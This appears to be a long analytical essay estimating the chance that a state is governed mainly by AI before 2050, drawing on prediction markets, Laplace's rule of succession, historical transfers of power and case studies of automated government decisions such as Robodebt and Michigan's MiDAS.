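Distant forecasts appear more accurate, probably because of the questions people asked. The calibrated score falls by about as much as the actual one, which means forecasters made more confident predictions about distant events, often that they wouldn't happen. Those events happened even less often than forecasters expected. This bias towards "yes" grew with distance, and community predictions on 798 Metaculus questions showed the same pattern. The study suggests that people neglect base rates and are reluctant to give a plausible-sounding event a very low chance when it is years away.

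It also fitted a correction for PredictionBook users with at least 25 forecasts. For outcomes more than five years away, the line is

corrected forecast = 0.8587 × forecast − 0.1089

This line would cut a 28% forecast to 13%. It would also turn 8% into an impossible minus 4%, so it can't be used for the low prices on AI officeholders. The study supports the direction of the error, but it doesn't recommend such a formula for adjusting long-range forecasts.

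None of this evidence tests forecasts made 34 years ahead. PredictionBook's data covered 13 years, and according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, only eight Metaculus questions could be scored five years before they resolved. The forecasts also aren't independent, since one shock, such as the pandemic, can make many predictions from the same period wrong. Manifold's site-wide calibration record, which it cites as proof of accuracy, can't include any market that began decades before its deadline, because the site is only a few years old.

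Forecasts about AI itself may err in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating AI progress. An AI president requires a capable system and a country willing to install it, and forecasters could underestimate how soon such a system will exist while overestimating the chance that a country will install it.

### AI forecasters

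AI systems can now research a forecast in minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It estimates from Metaculus data that the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for top professionals, and were gaining 0.9 points a month. The estimate extends a trend line and adds nine months of progress to account for software that guides a model through its research.

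Results were similar when humans and AI systems competed directly. Humans took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, that system had fallen to about 40th, while two of the humans and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Luck strongly affects the rankings with so few questions, and the best humans and the best AI systems are too close to separate, according to the post.

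Those contests reward short-term predictions, such as who will win a coming election. On a longer question, whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, systems from FutureSearch and Preseen gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake. According to the post, there is less evidence on how superforecasters handle distant, society-wide or very unusual events. It also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect no great improvement even on ordinary geopolitics because they think trained humans are already close to the limit that chance sets.

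AI forecasters could still improve thin markets. The FutureSearch forecast cost only $8, and cheap research makes wrong prices easier to find, but traders would have to wait just as long for the payout.

### Which small forecasts deserve more weight

The reason to use these forecasts is that the usual alternative is one person's guess. Metaculus finds that its community prediction beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. Even PredictionBook users who made only one forecast had some information. Their Brier score was 0.245, barely better than always answering 50%, but it would have been 0.220 if they had been less confident. Users with more than 100 forecasts scored 0.153, so a small group with long records can be more useful than a larger group of newcomers.

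Traders also have more reason to correct a high price than a low one. On Manifold's market for an AI-managed trial in an American city by 2035, priced at 77%, a trader certain of "no" would expect to earn more than 15% a year, compared with 0.25% a year in the 2060 market. The 77% is therefore harder to dismiss, although the market has little trading and loose criteria. Its deadline is also close enough for forecasters to learn from the result.

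A forecast deserves more weight if it fits with the prices of related events, and if its participants explain their reasoning and update it when news arrives. For a market, a deep pool matters more than having many traders who each bet a few mana. With 10,000 mana in the pool instead of 100, the 20-mana purchase would have moved the price from 8% to about 8.1%.

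## Base rates when the event has never happened

Forecasters who distrust a thin market can start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among similar past cases. On the test of final authority, the base rate for government by AI is zero, because no AI system has ever had the last word on a state's laws, budget and senior appointments. That does not mean the chance before 2050 is zero, since every institution had a base rate of zero until the first country adopted it.

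The count is this simple only for final authority. Computers already settle many routine cases, so a base rate based on the number of cases decided has to start from the number they settle now.

### What 70 blank years rule out

A long run of years without an event is strong evidence against a high yearly chance but weak evidence against a low one. If AI had had a 10% chance each year of coming to govern some state, the chance of 70 years passing without it happening would have been about 0.06%. With a yearly chance of 1%, that figure rises to 49%, and with 0.1%, to 93%. The record is therefore little help in choosing between 1% and 0.1%, although over the 23 years from 2027 to 2049 they imply very different total chances, 21% and 2%.

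Statisticians often set the upper limit for the yearly chance of an event at the value that would produce so many years without it only 5% of the time. For 70 years, that limit is 4.2% a year, which compounds to about 63% over the next 23 years. The record alone is therefore compatible with any probability from zero to that figure. To get a single figure, a forecaster has to assume which yearly chances were plausible before seeing the record.

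### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, supplied such an assumption in the 18th century. His rule of succession treats the yearly chance *p* as constant but unknown, and starts with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average over all values of *p* is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 1)

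By the same step, the chance of *n* + *m* blank years is 1 / (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next *m* years are blank, given that the first *n* were:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is whatever remains:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

A year counts as a success if some state completes 365 days of government by AI in it. Then *m* is 23, for 2027 to 2049, and the chance depends on *n*, the number of past years without a success. Counting from 2023, *n* is 4 and the chance is 23/28, or 82%. Counting from 1957, *n* is 70 and the chance is 23/94, or 24%. Counting from 1649, *n* is 378 and the chance is 23/402, or 6%.

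There is a reason to choose each of these dates. The first full year after ChatGPT's release was 2023. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 is the usual starting point for AI research, and Davidson (2021) used it to forecast when AGI would arrive in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Historians conventionally date the modern system of states to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

The 1649 start is the weakest of the three, because a century without computers is no evidence about whether a state would let a computer govern. The 2023 start uses hardly any evidence. Before a single year has passed, the rule gives a 96% chance that the event will happen within 23 years, and four years without it lower that only to 82%. Starting in 1957 seems a reasonable compromise, though most of those 70 years are poor evidence too. Soviet and Chilean planners were pursuing government by computer within two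 decades of 1957, but their machines could not have run a ministry, let alone a legislature.

### Counting each state separately

There are 193 UN member states, and any of them could be the first. It seems that this should raise the probability a great deal. If each state in each year is a separate trial, the record since 1957 contains 193 × 70 = 13,510 failures, and the next 23 years contain 193 × 23 = 4,439 further trials. The rule then gives

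4,439 / (13,510 + 4,439 + 1) ≈ 24.7%

The result is almost the same as before because multiplying by 193 increases past failures and future opportunities by the same factor. Only the 1 in the denominator stays the same, and it has little effect when there are thousands of trials.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, explain the general pattern with an invented region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If each year is a trial, it is 48%. The data are the same in both cases, but each choice of trial brings in a different assumption about how likely earthquakes were at the start. As the slices of time get thinner, the answer settles at

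*t* / (*T* + *t*)

where *T* is the time observed so far and *t* is the time to come. Sevilla and Erdil recommend this version because it doesn't depend on the slicing. With *T* = 70 and *t* = 23 it also gives 24.7%.

This calculation assumes 193 states throughout, although many of them were not independent in 1957. With an average of 150 states since then, the chance would rise to 30%.

The calculation also assumes that all states share one unknown chance, so a year without an AI government in France is evidence about Fiji. A forecaster who instead gave each state its own unknown chance, unrelated to the others, would get 24% for each state and near-certainty that at least one would have an AI government by 2050. This absurd result arises because each state's estimate ignores the absence of AI governments in the other 192.

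### The first-year problem

Laplace's rule behaves as if somebody had seen one success and one failure before the real observations began. The imaginary success keeps the estimate from falling to zero, but it is also responsible for much of the result. The British mathematician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, known as the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of *p* close to 0 and close to 1. It amounts to half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After *n* blank years, the chance for the next single year is 0.5 / (*n* + 1), and the chance of at least one event in *m* years is very nearly

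1 − √((*n* + 0.25) / (*n* + *m* + 0.25))

| Counting begins | Blank years | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 82.1% | 60.5% |
| 1957 | 70 | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| 1649 | 378 | 5.7% | 2.9% |

For the two longer records, the Jeffreys figure is about half of Laplace's. If the 193 states are counted separately, starting in 1957, the result again stays at 13.2%. The historical record gives no reason to prefer either prior.

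A more serious fault is that both give the event a 50% chance of happening in the first year, before anything has been observed. If the count begins in 1957, that is the chance that an AI would govern a state in the year after researchers first met to discuss AI. Laplace's rule would have put the chance by the end of 1966 at 91%. With 193 states as separate trials, it would have given 99.5% for 1957 alone.

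Davidson found the same fault when applying the rule to AGI, and replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance. If that chance is 1/*N* and there is still one imaginary success, the formula becomes

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

which is Laplace's when *N* = 2. For AGI, Davidson preferred first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as a central value. Applied to AI government purely as an illustration, they give these probabilities for 2027 to 2049:

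| First-year chance | Counting from 2023 | Counting from 1957 | Counting from 1649 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 82% | 24% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 12% | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The start date determined the answer under Laplace's rule, but it matters little once the first-year chance is low. Someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from a few decades without the event. But the forecaster now has to defend the first-year chance, and Davidson called the arguments for the AGI range fairly weak. Those arguments also leave out all evidence about how close AI researchers were to their goal. Some of that evidence has since become very strong, though it bears much more on whether AI could govern than on whether people would let it.

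There is a further possibility, that the event will simply never happen. Laplace's rule gives this no weight at all, since it expects every possible event to happen if people wait long enough. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes an alternative by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that gives such a universal statement a positive probability. In its simplest form, it splits the initial belief evenly between "never" and Laplace's assumption. After *n* blank years, the probability of "never" is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is 71/72 for a count from 1957. The chance of AI government by the end of 2049 then falls from 24% to

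(1/72) × (23/94) ≈ 0.3%

This is too severe. "Never" does so well partly because its rival gave even odds in 1957, which was a very bad prediction. And the fact that no machine could govern in 1960 is weak evidence about whether one could in 2040.

### When the chance changes from year to year

All these versions assume that the yearly chance is constant but unknown. That assumption fits AI poorly, because a computer of 1957 and a language model of 2026 don't offer a government the same opportunity. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises this objection for AI development, where improving technology presumably makes success more likely over time. It also notes that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. The first error makes the estimate too low and the second makes it too high, but there is no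 reason to expect them to cancel out.

One solution is to give later years more weight. Suppose each year since 1957 offered 3% more opportunity for the event than the year before. The 23 years to the end of 2049 would then contain 53% of all the opportunity from 1957 onwards, and the formula from Sevilla and Erdil would give a 53% chance of the event happening in those years. With 10% yearly growth, it would give 89%, because faster growth gives the earlier years without the event less weight.

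The choice of weights also made a large difference to AGI forecasts. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counted as one trial. Measuring trials by the computing power used in AI gave a central estimate of 15%. In another test, Davidson started the count in 5000 BC and got 0.22% when all years had equal weight. Giving ancient years less weight raised this to about 3%, whether the weights followed world population, the rate of economic growth or the rate of technological progress.

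None of these weights measures governments' willingness to hand power to AI. Computing power can grow tenfold while every parliament still wants to keep its powers, and a serious accident could make governments less willing just as the systems become more capable. Growth in technology is a good reason to discount the early years in which no state adopted AI government, but not to multiply the chance of adoption by the same factor.

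The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same formula as Laplace by assuming that an observer is unlikely to be looking at a special moment. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, granted that Gott's rule contains some truth but denied that it has universal predictive power. The rule fits AI government badly because 2026 is a special moment. People are asking the question now because AI has recently improved so much.

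A forecast is more useful if it estimates separately whether AI will become capable of governing and whether any state will then choose to let it. Years in which AI could not govern provide no evidence about that choice, so the evidence has to come from other institutions. For AGI, Davidson similarly recommends deriving a rough estimate from each of several reference classes and weighting the estimates by relevance.

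### How long radical institutions waited for a first adopter

The answer is yes if even one state is governed mainly by AI before 2050. Three earlier innovations give some idea of how long it takes for a first state to adopt an institution once it is feasible.

| Institution | Feasible from | First adopter | Delay | Latest date for AI to become feasible, with the same delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
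| Bitcoin as legal tender | 2009, when bitcoin began | El Salvador, 2021 | 13 years | 2036 |
| Internet voting in a nationwide election | 1991, when the web became public | Estonia, 2005 | 14 years | 2035 |
| Women's vote in national elections | 1853, when New Zealand first elected a parliament | New Zealand, 1893 | 40 years | 2009 |

The last column counts back from 1 January 2049, the latest day a year of AI government could begin and still end before 2050. If AI could run a state competently by 2035 and the first adopter took as long as Estonia did, that state would just meet the deadline. If the delay were more like the one for women's suffrage, it is already too late for any state to meet it.

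The delays depend on debatable starting points. Internet voting took only three years if counted from 2002, when Estonia began issuing identity cards with digital signatures. Women's suffrage needed no new technology, so its delay could be counted from the first American federal elections in 1788–89, which would make it more than a century. Suffrage had the longest delay and was the only one of the three to change who held final authority, because it enlarged the electorate. Parliaments that adopted Bitcoin or internet voting could still reverse their decisions.

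Selection bias is a bigger problem than the dates. All three ideas are on the list because somebody adopted them. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that betting markets should choose a state's policies, but no state has done so, and a list of first adoptions leaves that case out. The three cases alone give three adoptions in 67 years of waiting, which implies a 64% chance that a feasible idea is adopted within 23 years. If we added 27 comparable ideas that had each gone 50 years without being adopted, the chance would fall to 5%. The 27 is invented, because nobody has a complete list of radical institutions that every state turned down. Davidson found the same bias in a list of 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and made a deliberately conservative estimate to allow for it.

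El Salvador's adoption of bitcoin is a recent case in which one determined leader was enough to bring about a change no state had made before. President Nayib Bukele's party controlled the legislature, which passed the bitcoin law in June 2021 (La Opinión, *Qué pasó con el experimento de Bukele de convertir a El Salvador*, 2026). The law took effect about three months later, on 7 September (Muth, *Bitcoin in El Salvador after 5 years*, 2026). The government set up a $150 million trust fund and offered citizens $30 each to download its digital wallet. A leader with similar control of parliament could give powers to an AI system just as quickly, at least where doing so required no constitutional amendment.

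Most Salvadorans did not adopt bitcoin. A January 2025 survey cited by La Opinión found that 91.8% of them had not used it in the previous year. Cryptocurrency wallets carried 0.7% of the money that Salvadorans abroad sent home between January and April 2026. A law can give a technology official status without much changing what people do, and the same may be true of Diella's rank as an Albanian minister.

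On 29 January 2025, El Salvador's congress ended the requirement to accept bitcoin to meet a condition for a $1.4 billion credit line from the International Monetary Fund, according to bne IntelliNews' *El Salvador's bitcoin dream falters despite lofty crypto hub ambitions* (2025). bne IntelliNews reported that the amended law kept the contested term "legal tender", but La Opinión describes the dollar as once more the only legal tender.

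The Central African Republic, the second country to make bitcoin legal tender, reversed its decision sooner than the first. Its national assembly passed the law unanimously on 21 April 2022, according to Central Banking's *Central African Republic makes cryptocurrency legal tender*. Parliament repealed bitcoin's status on 23 March 2023, also unanimously, after pressure from the country's partners in a regional monetary union, according to Central Banking's *CAR to drop crypto as legal tender*.

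Two of 193 states have made bitcoin legal tender, and both reversed the policy under outside pressure. The Central African law lasted 336 days from vote to repeal. An AI government that lasted as long would miss the 365-day requirement by 29 days, but one that lasted as long as El Salvador's bitcoin policy would easily meet it. The two cases suggest that a small state can be first and act fast, but that lenders and neighbours may have more influence over it than over a large state.

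### Rulers who gave up the last word

First adoptions show how fast a state can take up something new, but they are weaker evidence of whether rulers will accept a decision-maker they can't overrule. Rulers have accepted such decision-makers many times, though nearly always in a single field.

The 21 states that use the euro have given the European Central Bank final authority over their interest rates, and their governments may not instruct it. All 27 members of the European Union accept its Court of Justice as the final interpreter of EU law. A currency board is closer to government by machine than either of these, because it replaces officials' judgment with a rule. Argentina set up a currency board in 1991 that required its central bank to exchange pesos for dollars at one to one and hold reserves to back the pesos.

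Governments usually make such transfers to gain credibility. A finance minister who controls interest rates will be tempted to cut them before an election, and investors know this, so a government may do better by giving up control. An AI system could serve the same purpose if the public trusted it to apply rules impartially. This is probably the best argument from precedent for a voluntary grant of power to AI.

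These cases include dozens of states, but none of them handed over control of laws, budget and senior appointments together. The clearest example of a state that did is Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion of the British Empire. Its legislature voted to give up self-government in 1933, when the country was close to bankruptcy, and a commission appointed by Britain ran it from 1934 until 1949. Including mergers between states would add more examples. East Germany gave up all three powers when it joined the Federal Republic in 1990, but its citizens gained votes in the larger state, whereas Newfoundlanders had no elected government under the commission.

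When a count starts with its first success, Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving that success out as evidence and using *t* / (*T* + *t*). Starting with Newfoundland in 1934, there have been 93 years up to the end of 2026, so the chance of another such transfer by the end of 2049 is

23 / (93 + 23) ≈ 20%

That covers a transfer to any outside authority, and every recipient so far has been human. If one transfer in ten went to an AI system, the chance would be about 2%. The one in ten is an assumption, and a single historical case can't support a precise estimate.

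Selection bias affects this class. The well-known transfers tend to be those that lasted or collapsed spectacularly, and rulers who consider giving up power but decide against it usually leave no public record. The cases also come from periods when the only possible recipients were foreign governments, courts and committees of experts. A ruler who would never submit to a foreign commission might accept a domestic AI system, or might object to it even more.

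Many of the transfers were also reversible. Argentina abandoned its currency board in early 2002, during an economic crisis, and the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020. Central bank independence that rests only on an ordinary statute would fail the test of final authority, because parliament can take it back.

### Government technology projects and their deadlines

A state could also plan to be governed mainly by AI and carry out the plan. For this path, the relevant base rate is how often governments finish large technology projects on time. There is no good count of national technology targets, but there are figures for individual projects.

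Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, analysed 5,392 IT projects with a total cost of $56.5 billion. They found that costs follow a power law, in which most overruns are fairly small but extreme ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Schedule overruns followed the same pattern in the projects for which they had data. They also cite several smaller counts:

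| Projects | Result |
|---|---|
| US Department of Defense IT projects, fiscal year 2020 | 35% within budget |
| Six Dutch government information systems | One on schedule, and one within budget |
| 106 software projects at one company | Took twice as long as estimated, on average |

Of the projects in the table, only the Dutch ones show whether a government met its deadlines. One of the six succeeded, which gives a rate of 17%, or 25% under the rule of succession, which adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure. The researchers who studied those six were looking for early warnings of overruns, so they may have picked troubled projects. The larger sample probably has the opposite bias, because it contains only completed projects and the abandoned ones were presumably among the worst.

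Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest a reason for the extreme overruns. The parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can force changes in others, and their computer simulation showed how such chain reactions can produce very large overruns. Automating a whole government would mean joining tax, benefit, identity and court systems, which all exchange data, so the project would have more ways to go wrong than one that automates a single office.

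Still, even a long-delayed project could finish before 2050. A government that promised in 2026 to hand most of its routine decisions to AI within three years could take seven times as long and meet that deadline. The record of delays is therefore a weak argument against plans that already exist, such as the one the United Arab Emirates has announced. It matters more for plans that start late, since a ten-year programme that began in 2035 and took twice as long as promised would finish in 2055. Abandonment is a greater threat to the early plans than delay, but we can't estimate how common it is from a sample of completed projects.

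## Administrative decisions already made by computers

In some governments, computers already make most decisions, if every decision counts equally. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that 13 Swedish agencies made about 148 million decisions about people and businesses in 2019, and that software made 121 million of them (82%) without an official's involvement. It also found that none of the decisions used AI.

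### From an application to a decision

The office's full report, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (Riksrevisionen, 2020), describes how this works for parental benefit. A parent applies online, or on paper that the agency scans. The system then runs pre-programmed checks on the parent's insurance status, income, entitlement to benefit for this child, and any other benefit received for the same days. If the claim passes every check, the system grants it. Otherwise, a caseworker either decides it or fixes the problem and sends it back for an automated decision.

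Software decided 56% of parental benefit claims in this way in 2019, up from 28% in 2014. But it could only grant claims, and caseworkers made every refusal, including partial ones, so the system had less power than its share of decisions suggests.

People who disagree with a decision can usually appeal to a human. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, handled 53,213 first-stage complaints in 2025 and changed 26% of the decisions, according to its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). Officials therefore routinely overrule first decisions, but the 26% isn't an error rate for the software because the complaints covered manual as well as automated decisions.

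According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer in some Australian programmes, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, can only order a new assessment, after which the software decides again. If that is right, the software has almost final authority over individual cases in those programmes, although parliament could take that authority back.

### The laws that make an output a decision

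A computer's output has no legal force unless the law gives it some. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive interest on a tax debt. An official had entered figures into a template without intending to waive anything. Most of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

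Australian statutes avoid this problem by attributing the computer's decision to a person. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the head of the department can arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats each result as the head's own. Australia's Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

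Germany also requires specific permission, in another legal provision, before an authority can issue a decision entirely by machine, and the case must leave no room for discretion or judgment. Both conditions are in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. One provision that gives this permission, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, covers notices about the broadcasting fee.

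In Germany, tax and social welfare have their own procedural codes, and tax offices can assess a return by machine unless the case calls for an official. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report in *Germany* that public authorities have barely used fully automated systems. They attribute this partly to the restrictive law and also describe deep public distrust of how the state handles personal data. Software that advises officials is much more common.

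Sweden's rule is far more permissive. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision, and it doesn't ban automating discretion. But the statute alone doesn't explain Sweden's high share, because Swedish agencies had been automating since the 1970s and told the auditors that complex regulations were among the main obstacles to doing more.

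### How large the automated share is

Few governments count their automated decisions. The Swedish total is the agencies' own estimate, and it leaves out municipalities, courts and any agency that didn't answer the survey. These bodies would have had to make more than 94 million further decisions by hand in 2019, or about nine for every resident, to bring the automated share below half. That seems unlikely, so computers probably made most of Sweden's decisions by number.

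The shares for individual benefits and taxes are usually lower than the Swedish total. The Norwegian figures come from Nav and the Swedish ones from Riksrevisionen.

| Decisions | Year | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions by 13 Swedish agencies | 2019 | 82% |
| Swedish income tax returns | 2019 | 90% |
| Swedish parental benefit | 2019 | 56% |
| Swedish learner driver permits | 2019 | 56% |
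| Norwegian child benefit | 2025 | 64% |
| Norwegian parental benefit applications | 2025 | 59% |
| Norwegian sickness benefit applications | 2025 | 57–65% |

The Swedish total is high because the largest processes are the most automated. The average share of decisions automated in each of the 112 automated processes was only 69%, and in several it was below 20%. Income tax, parental benefit and learner permits produced about 8 million automated decisions, so more than 90% of the 121 million came from other processes. Many were probably small matters, such as vehicle charges.

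The range for Norwegian sickness benefit comes from two sets of figures in Nav's report. Nav estimates that it received about 3.4 million applications and says software decided almost 2.2 million of them, or 65%. It also says its new system handled 82% of new applications and decided 69% of those automatically, which is 57% of all new applications.

The share of decisions made by software at Nav, Norway's welfare agency, depends on what counts as a decision. Nav handled 4.9 million applications in 2025, of which about 1.5 million were not for sickness benefit. If software decided only the sickness, child and parental benefit applications that Nav reports as automatic, it decided between 42% and 47% of the total. But Nav also uses software that follows fixed rules to adjust many benefits every year without anyone applying. Its old-age and disability pensions went to 1.46 million people. If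 each person's annual adjustment counts as one more automated decision, the share rises to between 55% and 59%.

Nav says people have a formal right to appeal against such adjustments, which is a reason to count them. But a forecaster could reasonably object that raising a pension by a percentage that parliament or the government has already set involves no decision. Under the model resolution criteria, each formal ruling counts once, so an adjustment would count only if Nav issued it as a ruling.

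Estonia and Denmark also automate many benefits, and Estonia offers family benefits to new parents without waiting for them to apply. Neither country seems to publish a total comparable to Sweden's.

### Why high automation may keep the AI share low

Most of this software is rule-based. The Australian Senate report *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions existed before AI, and gives the example of a system that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation.

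Rule-based software makes it harder for AI to reach a majority of administrative decisions. Officials took part in 27 million of the 148 million Swedish decisions in 2019. If AI took over all of these, it would make 18% of the total. To make more than half, it would also have to replace rule-based software in more than 47 million decisions. The existing programs are cheap to run and give the same answer every time the facts are the same, so a language model could add cost and new mistakes without improving the result.

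Agencies might still make that change. Some told the Swedish auditors that outdated IT systems were an obstacle to automation, and one AI system that reads the regulations could eventually be easier to maintain than a hundred separate programs. But agencies could also use AI to write and update conventional programs that decide cases by fixed rules, in which case AI's share of the number of decisions would stay at zero.

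The Swedish figure of zero AI decisions is also seven years old, and agencies have since experimented with machine learning. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which pays parental benefit, used a machine-learning model to choose people for fraud investigations. Journalists reported in November 2024 that the model was discriminatory. The agency later suspended it after the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The model produced a list of people to investigate, so its output would not have counted as AI decisions even if the agency had kept using it.

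### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a rule that differed from the law. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the government compared these reports with annual income data from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and treated the average as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

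Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights they spent on benefit. The system averages the earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that the person was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. It therefore records an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, and the person receives a demand for A$5,850 although they owe nothing.

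At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 investigations of mismatches a week, about as many as staff had previously carried out in a year. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded that money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

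A lawsuit led the government to stop relying on averaging alone in November 2019. Later that month, the government conceded that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. A royal commission found in July 2023 that the whole scheme had been unlawful, and that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The software did what people had designed it to do, and officials and ministers kept it running for years despite complaints.

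Automated decision-making continued after the scandal. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, including one for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In July 2026, the government again said it would develop such a framework, according to Pollock (2026), *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

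Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on automated decisions on 7 September 2026 (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, and that automated decisions are expanding in aged care and disability support. A news report on Chaney's website (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

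### MiDAS and automated findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, started operating in October 2013. It compared what claimants had said with employers' records, in some cases by spreading a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. Anyone who didn't reply within about ten days could be found to have committed fraud and fined up to four times the disputed benefit.

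The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

People usually quote the 93% figure from an earlier review, which reversed that share of 22,427 automated findings. By the fuller count, the agency wrongly accused about 44,000 people or households, if each case concerned a different one.

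The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in August 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. It repaid about US$21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further US$20 million settlement. Michigan law now forbids basing a fraud finding only on a mismatch identified by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. Computers still do the routine work of processing claims and detecting mismatches.

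### Dutch systems that chose whom to investigate

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. A high score sent the application to an official, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials weren't told why an application had scored high, so they couldn't judge whether the reason was good.

People caused much of the harm that followed. The authority interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who failed to document a small part of the costs could lose a whole year's benefit. For example, a family that had received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid €200 of its own share would owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

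Journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. At the standard minimum of €30,000 each, compensation totals at least €1.2 billion. The tax authority abandoned the scoring model, but computers still calculate benefits.

SyRI, another Dutch system, combined personal data from many government databases to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the system was too opaque and had too few safeguards. The state had kept the risk model secret, so the judges could not verify whether the model learned from data. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. In 2024, parliament passed a broader law, which critics call "Super SyRI", on sharing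 data between public bodies and private partners.

None of these four systems is a precedent for AI making an official decision by itself. Robodebt and MiDAS made decisions, raising debts and finding fraud, but they followed fixed rules and did not learn. The Dutch childcare model and the Swedish fraud model, only one of which is known to have learned, used data to choose whom officials should examine but did not make the decisions.

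The failures also give little reason to expect governments to abandon automation. Courts and political pressure ended particular methods, often after several years, but the governments kept automating. These cases are a small and biased sample, since a system that an agency quietly switched off would never have become famous. Still, if scandals of this size didn't reverse the trend, smaller errors probably won't either.

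### Whether officials correct the machine

In the Michigan review, findings with some human involvement were wrong 44% of the time. That is about half the error rate of the fully automated findings, but still far too high for accusations of fraud. The comparison is only a rough guide to how much human involvement helps, because the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff, and the review doesn't show how carefully they checked them.

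Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants made a decision after receiving the same advice, labelled as coming from one or the other. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

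In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person they were judging, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when they had an unusually strong reason to be careful. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people trust algorithms more than human experts. They don't show that officials catch an algorithm's errors, because people can defer to both equally often even when the advice is wrong.

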